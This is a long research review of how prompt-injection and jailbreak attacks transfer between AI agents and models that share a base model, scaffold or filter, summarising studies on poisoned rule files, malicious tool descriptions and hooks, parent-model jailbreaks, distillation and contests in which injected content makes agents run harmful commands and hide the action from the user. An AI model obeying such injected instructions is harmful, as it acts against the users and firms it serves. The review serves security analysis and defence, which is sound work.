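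Voting helps little if the voters share a base model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse. In their hypothetical example, a bank-fraud system has five agents, all fine-tuned from one model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misreads, all five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues suggest testing for such blind spots by giving every agent the same set of new fraud patterns and checking whether they all miss the same ones. Their report covers agents within one organisation, not competitive markets. Gradient Institute, the organisation behind the report, says in a later article, *Scaling Sameness*, that the danger was largely theoretical when it issued the warning in 2025, but that evidence of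 correlated errors has since begun to support the warning.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration the strongest objection to monoculture. If everyone learns from the same records, a good option that starts with a run of bad luck may never be tried again. They prove that if everyone always picks what currently looks best, then over a long enough period, a group that pools its information is more likely than several separate groups to misjudge which of two options is better. For example, three shops that shared supplier ratings could all drop an honest supplier after a few late deliveries. However, pooling helps against exploits, because the first shop to overpay can warn the other two.

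They add that faults may be easier to find when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than many interacting ones. This applies to security, but it helps attackers too, since they can study that single target.

Finally, they expect competition to limit the harm, because a firm can profit from information that its rivals' shared algorithm lacks. Similarly, if attackers concentrate on the most popular model, a firm could benefit from using a rare one because it may be too small a target. But that works only if the rare model isn't much easier to break and the firm can tell which models its rivals use.

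### How much independence one dataset can provide

Training diverse models is expensive if every firm has to collect its own data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer can use a single dataset to train *k* models that rarely all fail on the same input. They study yes-or-no classification, where each input has one correct answer. Let *q* be the probability that a single training run produces a model that gets a particular input wrong. If the *k* models come from independent datasets, the probability that all of them get it wrong is *q*ᵏ. For three models and *q* = 10%, that is 0.1%.

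Their first main result, a negative one, is that in the worst case a developer needs more data than usual to push the probability of joint failure on an input down to γ, by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/γ). The reason is clearest for a rare group that makes up a share *s* of the population. A dataset of *m* examples contains nobody from that group with probability (1 − *s*)ᵐ. When that happens, all *k* models may fail on the group's members, and retraining on the same data can't supply the missing evidence.

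Other errors come from the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, and there retraining does help. Cohen and colleagues assume a training method with a particular kind of stability: if the random choices stay the same and only the dataset changes, the answer to any given input stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. They prove that if *q* is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the developer draws a dataset for which:

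P(all *k* models fail on the input) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

For three models, *q* = 10% and ρ = 0.0001, the limit is 0.93% for at least 99% of datasets. That is weaker than the 0.1% from independent datasets but much better than 10%. But such stability takes a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that for a modest number of models it is usually more efficient to collect a larger dataset and train each model on a separate part.

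An appendix deals with models that share a pretrained base, which is the usual situation for agents. Let *q*(*B*) be the chance that a model fine-tuned from base *B* gets the input wrong, and let E stand for the average over possible bases. If the fine-tuning runs are otherwise independent, then:

E[*q*(*B*)ᵏ] ≥ (E[*q*(*B*)])ᵏ

The left side is the chance of joint failure with a shared base, and the right side is the chance with separately trained bases. Suppose that one base in ten has a blind spot that makes models fine-tuned from it fail half the time, and that models fine-tuned from the other bases never fail. Each model alone fails 5% of the time in both cases, but three models with a shared base all fail together 1.25% of the time, compared with 0.0125% for three with separate bases. Cohen and colleagues note that repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair a blind spot in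 the base.

None of these results accounts for an attacker, because they assume that inputs are drawn from a fixed population. The positive result also requires *q* to be below one half. If a training method has a 99% chance of producing a model with at most 1% errors, the paper shows that *q* is below one half for at least 96% of inputs. A supplier who writes its own listings can search among the remaining inputs, which make up to 4% of the total, or try wording unlike anything in the training data.

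## Experiments on different products built on the same model

The most direct test of a shared weakness is to run the same attack on different scaffolds built on the same model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues did this with coding agents in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026). Rule files tell a coding agent how to work on a project, and developers often download them from strangers. The researchers hid text in a rule file to make the agent import a software package controlled by the attacker instead of a well-known one.

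Wang and colleagues used an automated search to refine the text on a stand-in for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B as the base model. They then gave the same text, changing only the package names, to five other agents running that model. The rates below cover only tasks in which the agent would normally have imported the genuine package.

| Agent | Average over five packages | Lowest | Highest |
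|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (source) | 94% | 82% | 99% |
| Pi Coding Agent | 96% | 91% | 98% |
| Aider | 78% | 50% | 98% |
| Cline | 75% | 43% | 88% |
| Kilo Code | 69% | 18% | 92% |
| OpenCode | 60% | 16% | 85% |

The five new agents average 76%. (The paper gives 71.55%, which doesn't match its own results for the individual packages.)

The attack also worked on other models, so sharing a model doesn't explain its success. When Wang and colleagues kept OpenHands but switched to 11 other models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack worked 78% of the time on average. When they changed both the scaffold and the model, it worked 75% of the time, ranging from 44% on Claude Code to 88% on Cursor with Cursor's own Composer 2.5 model. The comparison is rough, because the paper reports both 82% and 25% for one package on what should be the same agent. But the attack evidently relied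 on something common to most coding agents, probably that their models follow rule files closely. Firms using different models would therefore have been about as exposed as firms using the same one.

### An attack that depended on the model

Attacks hidden in the description of a software tool gave a very different result. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated five coding products from their leaked system prompts and tool definitions, and ran all five on Claude 4 Sonnet. The attack had to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user had asked for. They used a search to produce descriptions tuned to each agent's prompt, and compared these with hand-written descriptions adapted to each command from an earlier paper by many of the same researchers. They ran 100 trials on each agent, with ten user requests for each of ten commands. They then replaced Claude with GPT-5,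 Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn and reused the descriptions.

| Simulated agent | Tuned attack, Claude | Tuned attack, other models | Hand-written attack, Claude | Hand-written attack, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 92% | 45% | 38% | 11% |
| Copilot | 85% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Cline | 95% | 44% | 35% | 28% |
| Trae | 89% | 18% | 78% | 9% |
| Windsurf | 73% | 21% | 20% | 2% |
| Average | 87% | 26% | 50% | 10% |

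The tuned attacks can't show whether an exploit transfers from one scaffold to another, because each agent got its own attack. The hand-written attack was closer to being the same text for every agent, and its success rate ranged from 20% to 78% when the model stayed the same. When the model changed, the average was only 10%. Sharing Claude therefore seems to have mattered a great deal here. However, Xie and colleagues didn't develop any attacks on the other three models, so those models may just be more resistant to this kind of attack.

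Copilot's results are the oddest. Xie and colleagues attribute them to its prompt, which puts all the tool descriptions in one unstructured line, a format that other models may interpret differently from Claude. They didn't test this explanation by reformatting the prompt. The hand-written attack also lost almost all its effect on Copilot, although no search had tuned it to Claude, so the format is a more likely cause than excessive tuning.

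A scaffold also protects a firm better if the attacker doesn't know what is in it. With two training requests, the search reached 70% on average when it could use the agent's internal prompt and 20% when it couldn't. Using a similar prompt from the internet brought it back to 71%. Simulations also have limits. On the real products, the tuned attack averaged 50% and the hand-written one 2%.

### Cursor and Copilot with the same model selected

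Cursor and GitHub Copilot compete for the same customers, and both let the user choose a model. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore set both products to the same model and attacked them through a rule file in the same TypeScript project. They used 314 attacks, each with a different harmful task, and counted an attack as successful when the product ran a command that matched the attacker's aim.

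With Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.1% of the attacks succeeded on Cursor and 52.2% on Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 76.8% succeeded on Cursor (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) and 41.1% on Copilot. The product affected the success rate more than the model did. The two products differed by 17 points with Claude and by at least 32 with Gemini, while switching models within a product changed the rate by about 11 points at most.

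These totals leave open how many attacks beat both products. With Claude, about 217 of the 314 worked on Cursor and 164 on Copilot. The two numbers add up to 67 more than 314, so at least 67 attacks must have worked on both:

67/217 = 31% ≤ share of Cursor's successful attacks that also beat Copilot ≤ 164/217 = 76%

Copilot's overall rate of 52% lies inside that range, so an attack that succeeded against Cursor may have been either more or less likely than the average attack to succeed against Copilot.

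No published study seems to have run one exploit repeatedly on rival commercial products known to share a model and reported which ones it worked on. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they ran each attack only once, on mid-2025 versions of two products set to run commands without asking for permission.

### From an email assistant to a coding agent

An exploit may also carry over between products that do different jobs. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it emails containing instructions. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the email got past a defence, and the model then sent a particular message to a particular address. The levels differed in the defence, the number of other emails in the context, and the model (Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini).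 Participants made 461,640 attempts, and fewer than 1% of those in the larger first phase succeeded.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on GPT-4o, which had not been one of the targets. In the email assistant, 58% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then gave the same texts to a coding agent that also ran on GPT-4o but had a different system prompt and tools, and treated the emails as a data file to analyse. There, 37% succeeded, so the new scaffold and task cut the success rate by about a third.

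The attacks could work on the coding agent only because it, too, had a tool for sending email. The researchers also had a language model rewrite successful attacks for other goals. Of the new versions, 28% made GPT-4o upload a file and 45% made it delete calendar entries. This suggests that an attacker could adapt an exploit to another product with little effort, though it isn't strictly transfer, because rewriting produces a new exploit.

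### Rival defenders on one open model

A contest in March and April 2026 looked more like a market in which every firm uses the same model. Twenty-two teams built attackers and defenders on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so only the scaffolds differed. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), the organisers' full paper, reports the scored rounds, in which 22 attackers met 21 defenders, including one of each from the organisers. The 21 scenarios included approving expenses, ordering stock and labelling parcels. An attacker had up to ten rounds and could learn from the defender's replies, while the defender started afresh each time.

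Attackers won 20% of the battles that ran without a defender crashing or timing out (3,439 of 17,584). Their success rate against individual defenders ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%, though the low end rises to 8.5% if two crash-prone entries are left out. A good scaffold could therefore prevent most of the attacks that succeeded against a poor one.

Yet the defenders tended to fail in the same scenarios. Jain and colleagues compared the organisers' defender with the average of the other 20 and found a rank correlation of 0.95 across the scenarios. This may be partly because some scenarios are easy to attack on any model, but that isn't the whole explanation. In a separate run on gpt-oss-20b, the attacker got a parcel sent to the wrong address in all 50 battles. Attackers succeeded in only one of 45 battles against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined. Those three models are much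 more capable than gpt-oss-20b, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

The contest results don't show whether any one attack beat many rival defenders, because attackers wrote new text for each battle and the organisers report no test of a single text on all the defenders. Instead, the organisers sorted 1,433 winning attacks by style in Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*. Four patterns, such as inventing a prior approval, accounted for 46% of the wins, and each pattern worked in several scenarios.

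The exact wording of an attack was less dependable. About 9% of the successful attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes because of one word. In a separate test on three leading models, successful attacks worked only 67% of the time when replayed on the same model. A dishonest saucepan supplier might therefore do better reusing a trick that worked on one shop than copying the listing word for word.

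### Isolating the model's contribution

The b3 benchmark, which Bazinska and colleagues built from their attack game, reverses the experiment by keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model. It uses threat snapshots, each of which freezes an agent just before a single call to its model. A snapshot specifies the complete context at that moment, where the attack is inserted, and how to score the output from 0 to 1. Since every model receives the same poisoned context, differences in the scores come from the model and not the scaffold, except that developers of hosted models may add their own filters.

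Each of the ten simulated agents has three levels of defence: a minimal system prompt, a stricter prompt with more harmless data around the attack where relevant, and the minimal prompt with the same model acting as a judge. Each agent faces 21 attacks five times at every level, for a total of 3,150 trials per model. The model's vulnerability is its average score.

In the first version, which covered 31 models, most models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, but the smallest were not. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones. Closed models generally did better than open-weight ones, but their developers' filters may explain some of the difference. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models in the published version, which confirms the findings on reasoning and size.

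Largely the same models ranked as most and least secure under the minimal prompt and the stricter one, so a firm that picks a more secure model can expect some benefit whichever prompt it writes. The ranking changed more between kinds of task. But two scaffolds can produce the same ranking even if different attacks succeed in each, so a stable ranking isn't evidence that exploits transfer between them. A snapshot also ends with the model's output, before permissions or a human check could stop the action.

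### The parts of a scaffold that can stop an attack

A scaffold can change which attack a model is most vulnerable to, as well as make the model less vulnerable. In *ClawSafety* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in the agent OpenClaw was most vulnerable to poisoned skill files (instructions that extend what an agent can do), which succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 45% for malicious emails. In another agent, Nanobot, emails succeeded 62.5% of the time and skill files 50%.

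Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt that told the model to distrust later text if it contradicted earlier text. Successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 battles to 70. Attacks that used forged reviewer scores to get a paper accepted had worked in 13 of 45 battles and now worked in none, but attacks that tried to leak another user's password still worked in 18 of 45. An attacker could still use the password exploit on a rival that had copied the same paragraph.

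**Filters.** *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time with no defences, 41.0% with a content filter, 23.4% with a content filter and a more structured prompt, and 8.7% with the complete set of defences. Filters can also weaken the attacks they miss. In the first phase of the email contest, attacks that a defence flagged would have triggered the email tool 19% of the time, while undetected attacks triggered it 4% of the time. One level also required the attack to extract a profit forecast from another email. On that level, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined.

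But filters that work on emails may fail on other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors on 100 poisoned rule files and 100 clean ones. One detector missed every poisoned file. The detector that caught the most poisoned files (80%) also wrongly flagged 34% of the clean ones, presumably because clean rule files consist of instructions too. Rivals that buy the same filter will also miss the same attacks.

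For some attacks, the scaffold matters far more than the model. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) studied malicious updates to hooks, commands that a scaffold runs automatically at set moments. In three of seven scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, changing the model hardly affected how often the attacks succeeded. Success rates differed between scaffolds mainly because of how they register, permit and isolate hooks.

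*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested malicious tool updates across four models and seven scaffolds. Updates that added instructions for the model to read succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. Updates that built the harmful operation into the tool's normal function succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, because the model only had to use the tool as usual. Firms that use unrelated models could therefore fail together if they install the same tool.

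Restricting one permission may not be enough. Liu and colleagues changed their attack so the agent no longer had to run the harmful command directly. In 277 of 314 attempts on Cursor, the agent instead wrote harmful code into a project file, where it would run when a developer started the program.

Lambda recommends explicit confirmation before any consequential action, but gives no figure for how much it helps. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both turned confirmation off, so their success rates apply to agents that act without asking. Wang and colleagues do show that a late obstacle can stop an attack. In 33 of 87 tasks, Claude Code started to use the attacker's package, found that it wasn't installed, and went back to the genuine one. A person asked to approve the installation might stop the attack at the same point, or might approve out of habit.

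## Experiments on models derived from the same weights

If two of the kitchen shops fine-tune the same open-weight model, the supplier can use the original model to prepare an exploit without seeing either shop's version. Researchers tried this kind of attack on image classifiers years before they tried it on language models.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, altered images of handwritten digits to make one network misread them, then tested a second network on the images, counting only digits it could read before the alterations. A second network trained from scratch still read more than 80% of them correctly, while one fine-tuned from the network under attack read only 17.5%. When both networks were fine-tuned from a common parent, the second read 70.6% correctly. Two shops with the same parent model resemble this last pair, so an attacker might do better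 to work on the parent than on one shop's model. However, these numbers come from one task with fairly strong alterations, and in another task a common parent didn't help the attacker.

Attackers need to know little about the fine-tuned network. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) describes an attack that requires only the public parent model. The attacks in *Headless Horseman* (2020) work without knowing the victim's training data or the categories it sorts images into.

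In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) fooled the image classifiers in 38 of 53 real Android apps (71.7%), including apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs. They extracted the model from each app, identified the public model it was derived from by comparing structure and parameters, and prepared the attack on a stand-in built from that public model. Because they prepared a separate attack for each app, the result doesn't show that a single image would fool many apps.

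### An attacker who has only the parent

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. Their attacker knows which parent model a firm used and has the parent's parameters, but can't see the firm's training data or query its fine-tuned model.

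Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, which would make almost any attack appear to transfer. Tan and colleagues checked for this by sending harmful requests with no attack added. The parent models and the fine-tuned models all refused nearly every request.

They measured attacks by the transfer success rate:

transfer success rate = prompts that work on both the parent and the fine-tuned model ÷ all prompts tried

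A prompt that fails on the parent model counts as a failure even if it works on the fine-tuned model. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the attack was weak against the parent or that it didn't transfer.

The table gives average rates over the five fine-tuned versions of each parent, using 100 harmful requests. The standard attack is GCG, an automated white-box search for text that makes a model comply. PGP is Tan and colleagues' method.

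| Parent | GCG, made on the fine-tuned model itself | GCG, made on the parent | GCG, made on Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b | PGP, made on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13b | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8b | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7b | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7b | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
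| Gemma-7b | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7b | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

With access only to the parent's parameters, the standard attack, GCG, succeeded against fine-tuned models 9.4% to 39.6% of the time. This was between a third and just over half of its success rate with the fine-tuned model's own parameters. In many of the failures, the prompt did not work even on the parent. For Llama-2-7b, for example, GCG succeeded against the parent only 45% of the time and against its descendants 24.4% of the time on average, so about 54% (24.4/45) of the prompts that worked on the parent also worked on an average descendant. The same calculation for the other seven parents gives 36% to 56%.

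PGP had success rates of 62.6% to 89.0% against the derived models, partly because it is a stronger attack on the parent model, Llama-2-7b. It succeeded against the parent 87% of the time, and about 80% of those successes carried over to the derived models. On two other collections of harmful requests, PGP's success rates were 54.4% to 93.4%.

### How much of this is inheritance?

The clearest evidence that shared weights matter is in the column for prompts made on Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b at once. Vicuna-7b is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. These prompts worked 40.2% of the time on descendants of Llama-2-7b and 0.6% of the time on descendants of Llama-2-13b. Meta trained the 7b and 13b models separately by the same methods, so they share a developer but no weights. The larger model's descendants are somewhat harder to attack, but GCG still succeeded against them 29.6% of the time when it had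 access to their parameters, so their greater resistance alone can't explain the 0.6% rate.

Shared weights don't fully explain why prompts transfer, however. The same prompts worked 19.0% of the time on DeepSeek's descendants, slightly more often than prompts made on DeepSeek itself. PGP depends even less on ancestry. Its prompts usually worked best when made on the true parent, but those made on an unrelated parent often still worked more than 60% of the time. PGP's high success rates are therefore a poor measure of inheritance, since many of its prompts would also work on models from another family.

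The averages also don't show whether one prompt can work against many firms. The standard attack succeeded on the five versions of Llama-2-7b at rates of 21%, 23%, 25%, 26% and 27%. The share of prompts that worked on all five could be anywhere from zero, if different prompts succeeded each time, to 21%, if the same ones kept succeeding. PGP's results are even less informative on this point, because Tan and colleagues prepared separate prompts for each target, using the other four versions as practice models. They had also fine-tuned those practice models with the same settings as the target, which a real attacker couldn't count on. PGP's success rate on a version of Llama-2-7b was 67% with three practice models and 59% with one.

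Tan and colleagues also made attacks on each fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b and tried them on the others, which is the case most like two rival shops. The attacks transferred at moderate rates, so a supplier who obtained one shop's model could use it to attack another shop, but the parent model is much easier to get.

### Other ways of adapting a model

Firms also adapt models in ways other than fine-tuning on example answers, so Tan and colleagues repeated the PGP attack on models they had adapted in such ways. They used only one of the general-instruction datasets for these tests.

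Preference training, which uses ratings of a model's answers to steer it toward better ones, lowered the transfer success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points but still left it at 54% to 76%. Low-rank adapters freeze the parent's parameters and train a small number of new ones. They gave rates 0 to 4 points higher than full fine-tuning. Quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory, changed the rate by at most 6 points in either direction.

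With 100 requests per model, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. But preference training lowered the rate for all eight parents, and adapters raised it slightly for seven. This fits the idea that the less training changes a model, the more of its parent's weaknesses it keeps.

Results differed only moderately with model size. PGP reached 58% to 85% on descendants of three models with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters, and 52% to 64% on descendants of two models with 70 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the larger models only with adapters, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might remove more of the weakness.

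### Why the weakness survives

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which represents what the model has computed so far. Fine-tuning usually changes most of these representations only slightly, because a model trained to handle invoices, for example, still needs nearly everything it had already learned about language. A prompt that pushes the parent model's hidden states away from those that lead to a refusal will therefore probably do the same to a model fine-tuned from it.

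Tan and colleagues tested whether they could use the parent model alone to predict which jailbreak prompts would transfer to its fine-tuned versions. They generated prompts on the parent, recorded its hidden states and noted which prompts also worked on each fine-tuned version. They then trained a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary between two groups of points, to separate the prompts that transferred from the rest, and tested it on a fine-tuned version not used in training. For Llama-2-7b, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more when it used hidden states from roughly the 15th layer onward. It was this accurate even when the new version had been fine-tuned on mathematics and none of the others had.

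That accuracy is less impressive if the test included many more failures than successes. About 24% of the standard attack's prompts transferred in this family, so a classifier that always predicted failure would have been right about 76% of the time on a test with the same proportions. Tan and colleagues say they balanced successes and failures for a closely related classifier. If they did so here, guessing would have scored 50%.

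PGP provides a separate check because it uses the classifiers to choose among possible wordings. When the researchers increased the weight on the classifiers' predictions from 0.2 to 0.8, the transfer success rate on one version of Llama-2-7b rose from 56% to 66%. The parent's hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about what will transfer.

The parent models in these experiments were chat models that their developers had safety-trained. Their descendants may have inherited flaws from that training rather than from the original language model. A firm that did its own safety training on the original model might inherit fewer flaws.

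Different jailbreaks may also exploit the same internal weakness. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) derived a correction to a model's internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and found that it also weakened quite different jailbreaks. Effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal signal that a request was harmful. If fine-tuning leaves that signal in place, models derived from the same weights would inherit the same susceptibility to many attacks.

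The explanation also fits the finding that jailbreaks hidden in images generally don't transfer between models that accept both images and text, although text jailbreaks often do. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that this is because each model converts images into internal representations in its own way, whereas text reaches every model as tokens. On this account, an attack on the representations transfers only if the two models' internal geometries correlate. Models with a common parent should meet that condition more often than unrelated ones.

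### Does similarity cause transfer?

If representations explain inheritance, any two models with similar representations should share weaknesses, even if they don't share weights. Angell and colleagues tested this in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to a standard set of harmful requests and tried the resulting 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. An attack may transfer more easily from model A to model B than from B to A, so they had 380 ordered pairs to compare.

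The similarity of two models was measured by comparing nearest neighbours. For each harmless prompt in a collection, its neighbours in a model are the other prompts whose hidden states are closest to its own. The similarity score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. If each model's list had ten neighbours for a prompt and four appeared on both lists, that prompt would score 0.4. This works even when the models' hidden states have different lengths, because it only compares which prompts are close together within each model. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

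Model similarity and a jailbreak's strength on the source model both helped predict whether it would transfer. Prompts that asked the model to play a character also transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Angell and colleagues think ordinary language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers rely on the quirks of a particular model.

Scoring only one answer per prompt would have given unreliable results. When the researchers scored ten, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score. Weak automated judges also misclassified some harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, which exaggerated transfer.

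Similar models may have other things in common, such as a developer or safety data, so the correlation isn't proof of cause. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments address this by making models more similar and then measuring transfer again. To preserve each student's safety training, the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student had written itself to the teacher's harmless answers. They then computed:

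transfer = average success on the teacher of all prompts whose average score on the student is at least τ

They raised the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.9 to focus on increasingly strong jailbreaks. Transfer rose in all three pairs at every threshold.

The jailbreaks and the teacher stayed the same, so each prompt worked on the teacher as well as before. This increase therefore means that a prompt's success on the student had become a better predictor of its success on the teacher.

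New attacks built on the student also improved, so closed weights may protect a hosted model less than its developer hopes. An attacker could pay for ordinary answers from the hosted model, train an open-weight model on them and use that model for white-box attacks, without sending the hosted model anything suspicious until the attack was ready. But the evidence comes from only three pairs of models, with one short training run for each, and one type of new attack.

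Harmful behaviour can also pass from teacher to student through harmless data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of two teacher models to make them behave badly, then trained students only on harmless data from those teachers. Tests on 100 jailbreak prompts showed that the students had picked up some of the bad behaviour. With Llama-2 as the teacher, the effect set in abruptly once the alteration passed a certain strength. The researchers deliberately corrupted the teachers, so this differs from inheriting an accidental weakness.

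### A defence that disguises the parent

Existing defences did little to stop PGP. A filter that looks for unnatural text made no difference, because the prompts read like ordinary language. Safety reminders in the model's instructions lowered the transfer success rate by at most 5 points. Two stronger methods, one that trains the model to consider a user's intent and one that disrupts unsafe internal activity, left the rate at 47% to 72%.

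Tan and colleagues propose that firms secretly rearrange the parent before fine-tuning it. Their method, PGP-Guard, reorders some of the model's internal units and rescales others without changing its answers. On descendants of four parents, it cut PGP's rate from 67.2–89.0% to 18.2–31.2%, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. An attacker could guess at the rearrangement, but the best of ten guesses averaged only 29.9%, and each guess took about 12 hours on a graphics processor.

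It isn't clear why this works so well. The changes cancel out within each layer, so the rearranged parent passes the same hidden states from layer to layer and is vulnerable to exactly the same prompts as the original. Any protection must therefore arise because fine-tuning then changes the model differently, yet the fine-tuned models perform their ordinary tasks as well as before. Other researchers should reproduce the result before firms rely on it. If it is confirmed, rivals could keep using the same parent while sharing fewer of its weaknesses.

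### From chat models to commercial agents

The fine-tuning in these experiments was light compared with what some firms do. Tan and colleagues trained most of their models for about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. For one model, they also varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which hardly changed PGP's success. But Cursor's own training accounted for about three quarters of the total computing used for Composer 2, and Bruckner found an NVIDIA model whose answers no longer resembled those of its documented parent. Kimi's weaknesses might not persist in Composer 2 as well as Llama's did in these small descendants.

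All the tests of inheritance in language models used jailbreaks. These tests are limited evidence about the saucepan supplier because the supplier doesn't need to overcome a refusal. Descendants may also inherit a weakness to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues' attacks relied on imitating the target model's style of reasoning, so they would probably also work on descendants that kept that style. Researchers could test this by giving the same poisoned listings to several fine-tuned models in the same scaffold, with unrelated models of similar ability for comparison.

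The experiments also left out the filters that developers run around their hosted models. This omission matters less for firms that run an open-weight model themselves, because they have no such filters unless they add their own. Angell and colleagues recommend adding them, arguing that an attacker can use distillation to get around safeguards trained into a model's weights, whereas a firm can test and replace a separate classifier without retraining the model.

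## Experiments on models from different developers

If attacks often work on models that different companies trained separately, rivals can share a weakness without sharing a supplier. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Papernot and colleagues (2016) with finding an early version of this in image classifiers. Small changes to an image that make one classifier misread it often fool others too. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on its own model and use it on one it has never examined. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggested that these attacks transfer because separately trained classifiers learn to rely on the same fragile patterns in the data.

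In 2023 Zou and colleagues did something similar with language models. They ran GCG, a white-box search, on open-weight models to produce short suffixes of near-gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. These suffixes also worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). Tan and colleagues later used GCG on fine-tuned models.

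Newer models seem much less vulnerable to such strings. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to build prompt injections on Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model. They then tested seven other models with only the injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

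| Target | Text tuned to one task | Text tuned to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The gibberish may not account for all the successes on the larger Qwen models, because each injection also contained the attacker's instruction in plain words. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks. The failures on other companies' models aren't conclusive either, because the search for gibberish strings worked poorly. Swapping tokens at random did about as well as following the model's gradients, so a better search might find strings that work on more models.

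### The Gray Swan competition

People can write injections that work on many more models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several model developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

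The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario paused an agent partway through a task, and the participant filled in one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To win, the participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attack makes the agent mark a critical deadline notice as read and omit it from the summary.

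The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (four others came from a trial round) and against Opus in 13. General ability was a poor guide to security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% on Gemini.

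Conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance. A supplier would rarely know so much about a rival shop's agent.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

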